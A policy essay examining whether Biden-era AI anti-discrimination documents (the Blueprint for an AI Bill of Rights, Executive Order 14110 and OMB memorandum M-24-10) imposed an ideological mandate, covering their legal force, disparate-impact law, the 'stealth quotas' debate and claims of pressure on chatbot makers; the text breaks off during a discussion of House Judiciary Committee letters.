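# Was Biden-era AI anti-discrimination policy an ideological mandate?

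## What the three documents required and whom they bound

Between October 2022 and March 2024, the Biden administration issued three documents that addressed, among other things, discrimination by artificial intelligence (AI). The first was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (the Blueprint), a white paper from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the President on science. Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110) followed a year later and covered AI broadly, from weapons risks to hiring software. The third, M-24-10, was a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. It set rules for the government's own use of AI.

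Conservative critics said the government used these documents to push diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) values into AI models. Defenders said the documents applied civil-rights law to new technology. Who is right depends on whether the policy bound anyone, and if so whom; whether officials asked for more than existing law required; and whether any of the policy covered the text and images that chatbots produce, as opposed to decisions about people.

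DEI refers to policies by which institutions try to recruit, include and serve people from groups they have neglected or shut out; critics regard it as an ideology. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, as when a landlord turns away Black applicants for being Black. Disparate impact is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral, whatever the intent. For example, the landlord might score applicants with software that isn't given applicants' race but rejects far more Black applicants than white ones. The Biden documents use the term "algorithmic discrimination", which covers both. OSTP's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* applies it to cases where an automated system contributes to "unjustified different treatment or impacts" that disfavor people because of a protected trait.

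### What an order or a memorandum can compel

An executive order is an instruction from the President to the executive branch. It can carry the force of law where it rests on a power that the Constitution or a statute gives the President. Even then, such orders generally govern officials and agencies and usually affect private people "only indirectly", according to a 1957 description quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. They last until Congress, a court or a President undoes them, according to the Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*.

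In an OMB memorandum, the director of OMB tells agency heads how to run their own operations. It cannot bind companies or citizens, and one commenter on the draft of M-24-10 questioned whether it could even require an agency to stop using software. OMB's published reply to comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), cites two statutes and the office's older power to set binding policy on government information technology.

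The earlier of the two statutes, the AI in Government Act of 2020, predates the Biden administration. Congress enacted it in December 2020, in the last weeks of Donald Trump's first term, and ordered OMB to send every agency a memorandum on AI. The memorandum had to set out good ways to find, measure and reduce "any discriminatory impact or bias" tied to a trait that federal nondiscrimination law protects. Congress gave OMB 270 days, until September 2021, but OMB issued no memorandum in that time. In 2022 Congress repeated the order in the Advancing American AI Act and, as Friedler and Selbst (2025) recount in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, told OMB to draw on Executive Order 13960, which Trump had signed in December 2020 to set principles for federal use of AI.

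The idea that OMB should write to agencies about biased AI came from Congress, but the statutes only partly support the policy's defenders. The 2020 Act requires OMB to "identify best practices" and "recommend approaches", and it requires agencies to publish plans for achieving consistency with the memorandum. It does not require an agency to stop using a system that falls short. For that requirement, OMB relied on a catch-all clause in the 2022 Act, which let the director address any other concern relevant to the "appropriate use" of government data, as well as on its general authority over information technology and Biden's order.

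### The Blueprint

OSTP published the Blueprint on 4 October 2022, after a year of panels, listening sessions and a formal request for information. Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022), in *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, the post that announced it, presented five protections "to which everyone in America should be entitled":

- Safe and effective systems. Developers should test a system before release and monitor it afterwards, and should be ready not to deploy it at all.
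- Algorithmic discrimination protections. Designers should use representative data, look out for proxies that stand in for race or sex, and test for disparities between groups.
- Data privacy. People should have a say over how others use data about them, and systems should collect only what the purpose needs.
- Notice and explanation. People should know that an automated system is in use and why it produced the outcome it did.
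- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback. Where appropriate, people should be able to opt out and reach a human who can fix a mistake.

One of the five principles in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights is about discrimination, though the words "diverse" and "equitable" appear in others. The Blueprint covers any automated system, AI or not, in government or business, that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services.

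The ideas were most of a decade old. Friedler and Selbst trace them to 2014, when a coalition of civil-rights groups published principles for "big data", President Obama's OSTP warned that data analytics could erode civil-rights protections in housing, credit and employment, and researchers held their first meeting on fairness in machine learning. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported racial bias in the errors of a tool for assessing defendants before trial. IBM, Google and Microsoft issued ethics principles over the next two years, and more than forty countries signed a set from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in 2019. Sorelle Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to M-24-10, so this is partly a participant's history, and it naturally stresses continuity. It also gives the critics some support, since much of the early work came from advocates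 with a cause. But fairness was hardly a partisan concern by the time OSTP took it up. A 2019 review of 84 sets of AI principles, which Friedler and Selbst cite, found it in more than half.

The Blueprint had no legal force. OSTP called it non-binding in the accompanying legal notice, *About This Document*, and wrote that it "does not constitute U.S. government policy". Under the notice, neither the public nor federal agencies had to comply with the Blueprint. The notice also disclaimed any intent to limit lawful police, security or intelligence work. Nelson and colleagues imagined project managers using the Blueprint as a checklist and parents using it to question school administrators.

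The Blueprint did not compel anyone, but critics who read it as a statement of intent are right. On launch day Alondra Nelson, who led the work at OSTP, said that the administration wanted "to really put equity at the center and civil rights at the center" of how people make and govern technology, as reported in The Columbian's *White House unveils artificial intelligence bill of rights*. The administration announced a batch of agency actions the same day, which Nelson and colleagues described as "only a down payment".

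### EO 14110: orders to some, encouragement to others

Biden signed EO 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 2 has eight principles for agencies to follow "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", covering safety, competition, workers, privacy and more. The fourth, section 2(d) of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), requires AI policies to be consistent with the administration's "dedication to advancing equity and civil rights". Biden named two foundations there: the Blueprint, and Executive Order 14091 (EO 14091), his racial equity order of February 2023. The same paragraph mentions standards against "unlawful discrimination and abuse", but it doesn't say how far advancing equity goes beyond preventing unlawful discrimination. As a statement of policy, section 2(d) guided officials but placed no requirements on companies.

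The working provisions on civil rights are in section 7, where the verbs need watching. To the departments under his direct control Biden wrote "shall", usually with a date:

- On hiring, the Secretary of Labor had 365 days to publish guidance for federal contractors on nondiscrimination when they recruit with AI.
- On housing, the Secretary of Housing and Urban Development had 180 days to issue guidance on tenant-screening systems that may break the Fair Housing Act or other federal laws, and on how fair-housing and credit laws apply to advertisements that algorithms deliver.
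- On public benefits, the Secretary of Health and Human Services owed a plan, and the Secretary of Agriculture owed guidance to state and local administrators, both within 180 days. Their subjects included appeals to a human reviewer and whether the systems achieve equitable outcomes.

The Attorney General had to coordinate agencies' enforcement of existing civil-rights laws where AI was involved and to report within a year on AI in criminal justice.

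The order used softer language for independent regulators, which Congress placed at some distance from presidential control and which Biden left out of the order's definition of "agency". He "encouraged" the heads of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency to consider requiring the firms they regulate to check underwriting models for bias or disparities affecting protected groups. This suggestion probably had more potential to affect private business than anything else in section 7. If the regulators had adopted it, lenders' duties would have come from the regulators' own statutory powers.

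EO 14110 placed one set of direct requirements on AI companies, in section 4.2. Using the Defense Production Act, a statute on industrial capacity for national defense, Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from developers of very large models (provisionally, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) and from owners of very large computing clusters. Developers had to disclose their training plans, their security measures and the results of red-teaming, which is adversarial testing for flaws. The interim list of testing topics included biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and models that might copy themselves. The order's general definition of red-teaming gives discriminatory outputs as an example of a flaw, so the text does connect the reporting requirement to what models say. But section 4.2 required developers to report test results and set no standard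 for how a model should answer a question.

Under section 13(c), the order created no right that anyone could enforce in court against the government.

### How Blueprint practices became agency duties

Section 10.1(b), which is separate from the civil-rights section, directed OMB to turn practices from OSTP's voluntary Blueprint into requirements for federal agencies. Biden gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance on the government's own use of AI, and item (iv) specified that the guidance should contain "required minimum risk-management practices" for uses that affect people's rights or safety. Where appropriate, OMB was to include practices "derived from" the Blueprint and from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Federal Register text lists public consultation, checks on data quality, assessing and mitigating disparate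 impacts and algorithmic discrimination, notice to the public, continuous monitoring, and human review of adverse decisions.

OMB released a draft two days later, so its staff must have started it before Biden signed. The Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights law organization, welcomed the draft as an important step toward turning the Blueprint into "binding policy requirements" (LDF 2023). The final text supports that description. Friedler and Selbst compared it with the Blueprint and found the same three categories of protected interest (civil rights, equal opportunities, access to critical services) and some nearly identical sentences on testing and human fallback. They argue that the NIST framework had less influence because NIST lets each organization decide which risks it cares about, whereas OSTP and OMB named the harms in advance.

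### M-24-10: binding rules for the government's own AI

Shalanda Young, then director of OMB, issued memorandum M-24-10 on 28 March 2024, the last of the 150 days allowed. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) applied to nearly the whole executive branch. Unlike Biden's order, it covered independent regulators, because the two AI statutes define "agency" more broadly than the order did. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Biden had only encouraged to look at lenders' models, therefore had to follow OMB's rules for its own models. The memorandum did not cover national security systems or agencies' regulation of other people's AI, and it exempted the intelligence agencies from the risk practices. Young also stated that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public".

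The strictest rules applied to "rights-impacting AI". A system falls into this class when its output is a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or entity, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunity or access to critical government services. An appendix lists uses that OMB presumed to qualify, including:

- predicting who will commit crimes;
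- screening tenants and job applicants;
- setting loan terms;
- deciding eligibility for benefits;
- catching students who cheat.

The first item on the list is AI that blocks or limits the reach of protected speech, a use that many conservatives would also want checked. The definition depends on how an agency uses a model, so a chatbot that helps staff draft emails falls outside the class, but the same chatbot falls inside it when it ranks job applicants.

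For rights-impacting systems, agencies had to write an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions, have someone outside the project review it, and keep monitoring it. They also had to look for and mitigate discrimination, consult affected communities, notify people harmed by a decision and, where practicable, offer a human alternative. For safety-impacting AI, a parallel class, agencies had the general duties but not the discrimination-specific ones.

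OMB moved the deadline from 1 August to 1 December 2024 after many commenters called the draft too aggressive. From then on, an agency had to comply or stop using the system, unless it had an extension or a waiver. An agency could ask OMB before 15 October 2024 for a single extension of up to a year, with a detailed justification and a plan. Its Chief AI Officer, a post that each agency had to fill, could also waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The waiver was less strict than the extension because it didn't need OMB's approval. The agency had 30 days to inform OMB, and had to recertify the waiver every year and, as far as the law allowed, publish a summary. Some commenters wanted budget penalties for agencies that ignored the rules, but OMB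 declined to commit to any. The requirement to comply or stop using a system was still binding for the four months until OMB replaced the memorandum in April 2025.

M-24-10 affected companies only as suppliers to the federal government. It did not cover federal grants, and it offered agencies advice on procurement without dictating contract terms. In a separate memorandum of September 2024, OMB told agencies to make sure that the AI they bought met the M-24-10 practices wherever it affected rights or safety. A vendor of hiring software that wanted federal business therefore had good reason to hand over documentation and test results. This commercial pressure was real, but it came from the government as a customer and applied to particular uses of a product inside government.

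| Document | Date | Legal force | Addressees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Blueprint | 4 October 2022 | None | Anyone who builds, buys or uses automated systems, voluntarily |
| EO 14110 | 30 October 2023 | Binding on executive agencies; no rights enforceable in court | Executive departments and agencies; independent regulators by encouragement only; developers of the largest models and owners of the largest clusters through reporting rules |
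| M-24-10 | 28 March 2024 | Binding on agencies' own use of AI, with waivers and extensions | Nearly all federal agencies, including independent regulators |

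## Whether the rules went beyond civil-rights law

OMB ordered agencies to look for and mitigate algorithmic discrimination, but it took its definition of the term from Biden's racial equity order, EO 14091, rather than from a statute. Whether the policy only applied existing law depends first on how that definition compares with civil-rights statutes.

### Equity and algorithmic discrimination in EO 14091

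Biden (2023), in *Executive Order 14091*, defined equity as consistently treating everyone in a "fair, just, and impartial manner". The definition names groups that have often gone without such treatment, including racial minorities, women, LGBTQI+ people, people with disabilities, rural residents and people in persistent poverty. Few conservatives would object to treating individuals impartially. But elsewhere in the order, Biden told agencies to deliver "equitable outcomes" and referred to "redressing unfair disparities", without explaining how officials should tell an unfair disparity from a fair one. Section 4(b) required agencies to design, buy and use AI, "consistent with applicable law, in a manner that advances equity".

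Biden's definition of algorithmic discrimination repeats the Blueprint's phrase, "unjustified different treatment or impacts", and lists the protected traits. Most come from statutes. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which governs employment, covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. In 2020 the Supreme Court read "sex" there to include sexual orientation and gender identity. Other statutes cover age, disability, veteran status and genetic information. No major civil-rights statute lists limited English proficiency, which Biden added to the Blueprint's list, though agencies and courts have long treated some language barriers as national-origin discrimination.

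Each statute also covers only certain fields. The genetic information statute, for example, applies to employers and health insurers but not landlords, whereas Biden's definition covers each of its traits in every field. His definition of equity goes further because it includes people who are poor or live in rural areas, and federal law does not generally forbid treating people worse for either reason.

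The harder word is "impacts". Disparate-impact law began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither requirement had much to do with doing the work, and both shut out Black applicants disproportionately. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. Lawyers at the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), who are hostile to the doctrine, set out how a case now runs:

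1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The word "unjustified" in Biden's definition serves roughly the same purpose as the second and third steps, so the defenders have a good case on this point. But he did not state what counts as a justification.

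How much the word "impacts" added to existing law depends on the field. In 2015 the Supreme Court recognized disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but warned that a statistical disparity alone could not establish liability. The Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that the Constitution forbids only purposeful discrimination. Title VI of the 1964 Act also reaches only intentional discrimination, though agencies had extended it to disparate impact by regulation. It covers recipients of federal money, not programs that federal agencies run themselves. "Impacts" therefore added little to Title VII when an agency screened its own job applicants. But when an agency checked benefit claims that it handled itself, generally no statute prohibited an unintended racial disparity, so a duty to look for one and reduce it went beyond the law.

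### The four steps in M-24-10

The duty that bound agencies was in M-24-10. For rights-impacting AI, Young required four steps:

1. Document. The agency had to record any use of data about a protected class. It was also supposed to check for proxies, such as a zip code that stands in for race.
2. Test. It had to find out, in real-world conditions, whether the model's performance differed significantly between demographic groups. The examples of performance were accuracy, precision and reliability in predicting outcomes.
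3. Mitigate. It had to reduce disparities that caused or prolonged unlawful discrimination or "harmful bias", along with any that would "decrease equity".
4. Stop. It had to stop using the AI for decisions if it could not adequately mitigate the risk of "unlawful discrimination against protected classes".

The third step was broader than the fourth, since a disparity can be lawful and still "decrease equity". If an agency tried to reduce such a disparity and only partly succeeded, step four did not require it to stop using the system. An agency that ignored the disparity did have to stop, unless it had a waiver or an extension, because step three was one of the minimum practices, and agencies generally had to follow those or stop using the system. OMB didn't specify how much mitigation was enough. A separate rule on monitoring made it even less clear when agencies had to stop, because it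 required them to discontinue AI when they could not sufficiently mitigate "AI-enabled discrimination against protected classes", without using the word "unlawful".

OMB's draft had gone further. Upturn (2023), a nonprofit that campaigns for equity in technology, quoted it in comments to OMB. The draft required agencies to address disparities that could "decrease equity, dignity, or fairness", and to stop using a system if "adequate mitigation of the disparity is not possible". In the final version, OMB dropped dignity and fairness and tied the fourth step to unlawful discrimination. Officials trying to push equity as far as possible would probably not have made those changes. But OMB kept "decrease equity" in step three and described the practices as "new requirements" that did not "direct an interpretation of" existing law, so by its own account the policy was more than a guide to legal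 compliance.

Some of the memorandum is DEI in the ordinary sense. Chief AI officers were responsible for "promoting equity and inclusion within the agency's AI governance structures" and bringing diverse perspectives into decisions. They also had to look for uses of AI that would advance both the agency's mission and "equitable outcomes", and an interagency council was to share lessons on "building a diverse AI workforce". Civil-rights law requires none of this. But the "equity and inclusion" duty concerned who took part in an agency's decisions, not what a model produced. None of these provisions was among the minimum practices, so an agency that neglected them did not have to stop using any AI system.

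### A worked example

Suppose an agency uses AI to flag suspicious benefit claims from two groups of 1,000 people each. Group A contains 100 fraudsters and group B contains 200. In both groups, the system catches 80% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 10% of the honest claimants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters flagged | 80 of 100 | 160 of 200 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 90 of 900 | 80 of 800 |
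| Total flagged | 170 (17%) | 240 (24%) |
| Accuracy (share of all claimants classified correctly) | 89% | 88% |
| Precision (share of flagged claimants who are fraudsters) | 47% | 67% |

An agency following step two would compare the system's performance in the two groups. Accuracy is almost the same and the error rates are identical, but precision is lower in group A, where 53% of the people flagged are honest, against 33% in group B. By this measure the system disfavors group A, which commits less fraud. If the system catches the same share of fraudsters in both groups and wrongly flags the same share of honest people, precision has to be lower in the group with less fraud.

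A disparate-impact analysis would start with the share of people flagged in each group, and by that measure the system disfavors group B. The agency could respond that its flags track fraud, and the challenger would then need to show an equally effective alternative. The word "unjustified" in EO 14091 leads to the same inquiry. "Decrease equity" could cover either gap, because Biden's definition of equity doesn't specify how to measure it.

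On the strictest reading, the difference between 17% and 24% is itself wrong, whatever explains it. A more accurate system wouldn't help. A perfect one would flag exactly the fraudsters, who make up 10% of group A and 20% of group B, so the ratio between the groups' rates would grow from 1.4 to 2. To equalize the rates while keeping the same scores, the agency would usually need a different threshold for each group. Suppose it raises the threshold for group B so that the system flags 170 people there. Even if 80% of those flags were correct, the system would catch only 136 of the 200 fraudsters. It would wrongly flag 34 of the 800 honest people in group B, about 4%, compared with 10% in group A. An honest claimant in group A would be more than twice as likely to be flagged because of their group, which is disparate treatment.

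The example assumes the number of fraudsters is known. But an agency learns it from past investigations, and if investigators looked harder at group B, part of the difference between the groups may come from that extra scrutiny. This is a good reason to investigate a gap in flag rates, even for someone who doesn't think the rates should be equal.

### Baker's "stealth quotas"

Stewart Baker, a lawyer and former general counsel of the National Security Agency, argued that policies like the Blueprint would lead to this kind of adjustment. *Stealth Quotas*, his post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, appeared a week after the Blueprint's release. It criticized both the Blueprint and the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan privacy bill then before Congress, and switched freely between the two.

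Baker argues that machine-learning systems are accurate, but nobody can fully explain how they reach their results, so a developer can't separate the legitimate causes of a disparity from the illegitimate ones. The developer can only retrain the system on data from an imagined fairer world or penalize it for results with the wrong demographics. In his view, either method builds in a quota and makes the system somewhat less accurate. Because this happens before a customer buys the product, neither the customer nor the people passed over can see it. In Baker's example, a university's model predicts grades well but selects many Asian students, so the developer retrains it to recommend fewer.

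Baker wrote that although the word "unjustified" in the Blueprint suggests that some disparities might be acceptable, "no such justification is in fact allowed in its framework". He also wrote that the Blueprint "would force the elimination of disparities" wherever automated systems matter to people's rights or opportunities.

Other passages concern only the bill, which listed "disparate impact" among the harms to mitigate and exempted discrimination aimed at "diversifying an applicant, participant, or customer pool". Baker's charge that quotas would be immune from lawsuits rests on that exemption, which has no counterpart in the Blueprint. His later post, *Congress is Preparing to Restore Quotas in College Admissions* (2024), is about a successor bill, not Biden's documents. In it, he complained that this bill lacked a business-necessity defense, so that an employer ranking lifeguards by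 a swimming test would have to adjust the scores.

The Blueprint's text contradicts both of his claims. The Blueprint was voluntary, so it could not force anything. It also allowed for justification. An organization that found a disparity was to document it along with "a justification for any continued use of the system". The Blueprint said that mitigation "may be appropriate" and that the organization should reconsider using the system if mitigation wasn't possible.

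Other passages support Baker's case better than the ones he quoted. OSTP openly went past the law in the Blueprint, recommending steps that would "extend beyond" legal protections to secure equity "even in circumstances where a specific legal protection may not be clearly established". The Blueprint advised developers to compare several models and select the one with "the least adverse impact", or otherwise find a system with fewer disparities, but it omitted Title VII's condition that the alternative be equally effective. It also discouraged using demographic data directly in a system, but made an exception for "using a system to counter discrimination", which could be read to permit the group-specific thresholds in the example above.

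### The civil-rights reply

Defenders can answer that disparate-impact law does not require quotas. An employer or agency may keep a practice with unequal results if it serves a real need and nothing else would serve that need as well. Biden's order and OMB's memorandum also told agencies to act consistently with applicable law, which restricts the remedy Baker feared. The 1991 Act forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was illegal discrimination because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would lose a disparate-impact suit. After the Court struck down Harvard's race-conscious admissions in 2023, a federal agency that set thresholds by race would have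 had very little chance of winning in court.

These limits are real, but "consistent with applicable law" is a stock phrase that gives little help to an official who has to mitigate a disparity and doesn't know how. *Ricci* also shows that officials sometimes discriminate to avoid a charge of discrimination. Baker's point about incentives is therefore stronger than his reading of the text. The Supreme Court had made the same point in 1989, when it warned that liability based on raw statistics would leave many employers with quotas as the "only practicable option". But Baker was writing a week after the Blueprint came out, so he could only predict that developers would respond this way.

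Upturn disputed his premise that reducing a disparity makes a model less accurate. It argued that for almost any prediction problem, developers can build several equally accurate models that differ in their effects on different groups. Its best example comes from research on the models the Internal Revenue Service uses to choose whom to audit. A model that predicted whether taxpayers had underpaid selected a disproportionate number of Black and lower-income people. When researchers had it predict how much taxpayers had underpaid, the selection shifted toward people who were richer and more often white. This change didn't require a separate threshold for each race, and the new target was arguably closer to what a tax authority should care about.

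This is a good answer where a developer has chosen the target or the data carelessly. It helps less where the groups really differ in what the system predicts, as in the fraud example, because any accurate model will then flag one group more often. It also faces a legal objection, because the Office of Legal Counsel maintains that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, choosing between two equally good models by their racial results could be illegal. The Supreme Court has not ruled on that practice.

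Civil-rights groups wanted OMB to go further. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, called the draft's requirements "critical" to advancing equity and protecting civil rights, and asked OMB to keep them. Upturn asked OMB to add a duty to search for less discriminatory algorithms, to make agencies collect or estimate data on race and sex wherever the law allowed, and to let agencies skip the discrimination tests only when a specific legal barrier stood in the way and no other method was available. The advocates had influence, but the final memorandum was milder than what they asked for. OMB kept the broader grounds for waivers almost word for word and did not write the duty to search into the four steps.

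### Federal enforcement since April 2025

In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, as JURIST recounted in *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). Much of the federal machinery has since gone:

- The Justice Department rescinded the disparate-impact parts of its Title VI regulations in December 2025.
- The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was doing the same, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
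- The Education Department followed on 23 July. As Ma (2026), in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, noted, the standard had mattered most for school discipline.
- The Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases in August, as reported in Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.
- The Department of Health and Human Services eliminated the standard under Title VI in a final rule, the subject of KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).

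The change most relevant to hiring software came on 9 June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that its guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. The opinion kept the doctrine as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, but presumed that requirements such as aptitude tests are job-related. An employer would only have to show that a practice rationally served a valid purpose. This is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Court imposed liability despite a finding of no discriminatory intent, and the Office had to argue that the risk of intent was still serious. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines for review.

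The statutes have not changed. The opinion leaves private lawsuits and state-law claims in place, as the National Law Review noted in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). It binds only the EEOC, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green in *The Death of Disparate Impact*. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil-rights protections remain enforceable, which the National Fair Housing Alliance welcomed (NFHA 2026). A company whose hiring software screens out far more Black applicants than white ones can still lose in court, though it now faces a much lower risk of federal enforcement.

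The fair test of the Biden documents is the law of 2022 to 2024, so the later withdrawals don't make a policy that followed that law a departure from it. They do show that the defense "we only applied civil-rights law" relies on two kinds of law. In employment and housing, disparate impact rests on a statute and Supreme Court precedent, and it remains law under an administration that opposes it. Under Title VI it rested on agency regulations, which a later administration could repeal. Disparate impact may narrow even where a statute supports it. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court limited a key section of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination, and the Office of Legal Counsel wants the same approach for Title VII.

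## Whether the policy changed what AI models say

M-24-10's rules on algorithmic discrimination applied to decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a benefit. But much of the anger on the right was about chatbots and image generators. Critics believed the Biden administration had pushed the makers of these generative AI tools to build in progressive views.

### Two accusations

Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee made the most detailed case in December 2024, in *The Federal Government's Attempt to Control Artificial Intelligence to Suppress Free Speech*. They treated EO 14110, AI companies' promises to the White House, NIST's guidance and federal research grants as parts of one effort, which they saw as a follow-up to the administration's dealings with social media companies during the pandemic.

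The argument is that officials can influence a model's answers without a law that dictates them. An AI company wants federal contracts and fears regulation. If officials ask it to reduce "harmful bias" and leave the term vague, its safest response is to train the model to avoid anything those officials might dislike. This is usually harder to notice than the removal of a social media post, because users never see the answer the chatbot would otherwise have given.

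The trade outlet MeriTalk reported that at a 2024 session of the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Ted Cruz, then its senior Republican, objected to the role EO 14110 gave NIST in developing standards and to NIST guidance that listed "historical, societal and systemic biases" among the risks of generative AI. The committee adopted his amendment to stop agencies from saying, among other things, that AI should be "designed in an equitable way", according to the newsletter Transformer. That phrase comes from the Blueprint. Congress never passed the amended bill.

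The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said in late 2024 that Biden officials had told him they wanted AI in the hands of a few large companies under close government control. David Sacks, later President Trump's AI adviser, blamed Biden's order for promoting DEI in models.

The same people also blamed the companies. When Google's Gemini produced its notorious pictures in February 2024, Andreessen wrote that the output was intentional and reflected its creators' ideology. Christopher Rufo, an anti-DEI activist who helped Sacks define "woke" for Trump's 2025 order on AI, said he had found DEI ideas in the models' "constitutions", the principles companies write for them. Senator Eric Schmitt, a Republican, instead pointed to the training data, telling a hearing that models are "only as good as the data that they're trained on" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Budd, Commerce Committee Colleagues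 Highlight Need to Bolster U.S. leadership*).

Government pressure and company ideology could both have contributed to biased answers. But a biased answer is evidence of government pressure only if something connects it to the government. If Andreessen was right about Gemini's creators, officials had little need to pressure them.

### What officials asked for in writing

In Executive Order 14110, Biden required developers of the largest models to report their test results and told NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming, which he defined to include looking for "discriminatory outputs". The reports were to follow those guidelines once they existed, so a company might eventually have had to tell the government how often its model produced discriminatory text. That never happened. NIST's draft guidelines for the largest models dealt with misuse, such as help with weapons and cyberattacks, and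 Commerce proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it. Willfully refusing to supply information under the Defense Production Act can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, but a bad test result carried no penalty.

In memo M-24-10, OMB encouraged agencies buying generative AI to require the results of red-teaming for discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe or deceptive outputs. Agencies faced no penalty for ignoring this advice, though a vendor that refused an agency's terms could lose the sale. Critics have reason to object to "inflammatory" and "misleading" in a government contract, because both words can be interpreted broadly. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Schmitt that most developers were eager to sell to the government and that "we have a lot of leverage here". Biden's officials had the same leverage, but they used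 it to suggest testing and did not specify what results a model had to achieve.

**NIST's guidance.** Congress ordered the AI Risk Management Framework in a law that took effect in January 2021, and NIST published it two years later. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including "fair – with harmful bias managed". In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, as EO 14110 had required. The profile lists 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions, some of which concern what models say, such as running standard tests for stereotypes and hateful content. NIST also noted that image generators underrepresented women and racial minorities when asked for pictures of CEOs, doctors, lawyers and judges.

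This is the best textual support for the critics, because a federal agency treated the demographic mix of a model's pictures as a risk to manage. But the profile was voluntary, with no penalty for companies that ignored it. It also warned against "homogenization", or overly uniform outputs, a warning that a conservative worried about a single approved viewpoint might welcome.

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test new frontier models for, among other things, "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination", and to prioritize research on avoiding both. The White House could not punish a company for breaking its commitments. The Federal Trade Commission can sue over deceptive public promises,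 but a pledge to prioritize research is so vague that a breach would be hard to prove.

This route fits the theory of informal pressure best. The White House dealt directly with the companies that make the leading chatbots while openly considering regulation. Still, the companies promised to look for discrimination, which most of them were already doing, and did not promise that their chatbots would give particular answers.

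**Research grants.** House Republicans had attacked the National Science Foundation (NSF) in a separate report in February 2024 for funding tools to "censor" speech at scale. The grants went to universities and nonprofits for software to help platforms and fact-checkers find misinformation in posts. This work didn't train chatbots, though one can object to it on free-speech grounds. NSF also funded research on fairness in AI through a joint program with Amazon, which they announced in 2019, under Trump. Grant recipients had to do the work they had proposed, but AI companies had no duty to use the results.

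Cruz also investigated the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit with federal grants, over DEI principles in AI code. He objected to the group's part in a Texas bill on algorithmic discrimination as well, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*. The privacy association IAPP reported his argument that EO 14110 inspired state bills that would burden developers with compliance costs. That is plausible, but these bills were mainly about decisions such as hiring and lending.

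### The search for unwritten pressure

None of these documents specified what a company's model should say about politics, race or sex. If officials gave companies such instructions, they did so in meetings, calls or emails, and the House Judiciary Committee looked for evidence of those.

On 13 March 2025 Jim Jordan, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to the 16 companies that had signed the voluntary commitments, asking for their communications with the Biden administration. He wanted to know how far the executive branch had "coerced or colluded with" AI companies to censor, according to his announcement, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The request covered five years and terms such as "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination". Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas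 tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* described these as subpoenas, but they were letters, which a company can decline to answer. The committee labels them as letters in its running list, *Letters*, where it labels a demand sent to Alphabet a week earlier, about censorship more generally, as a subpoena.

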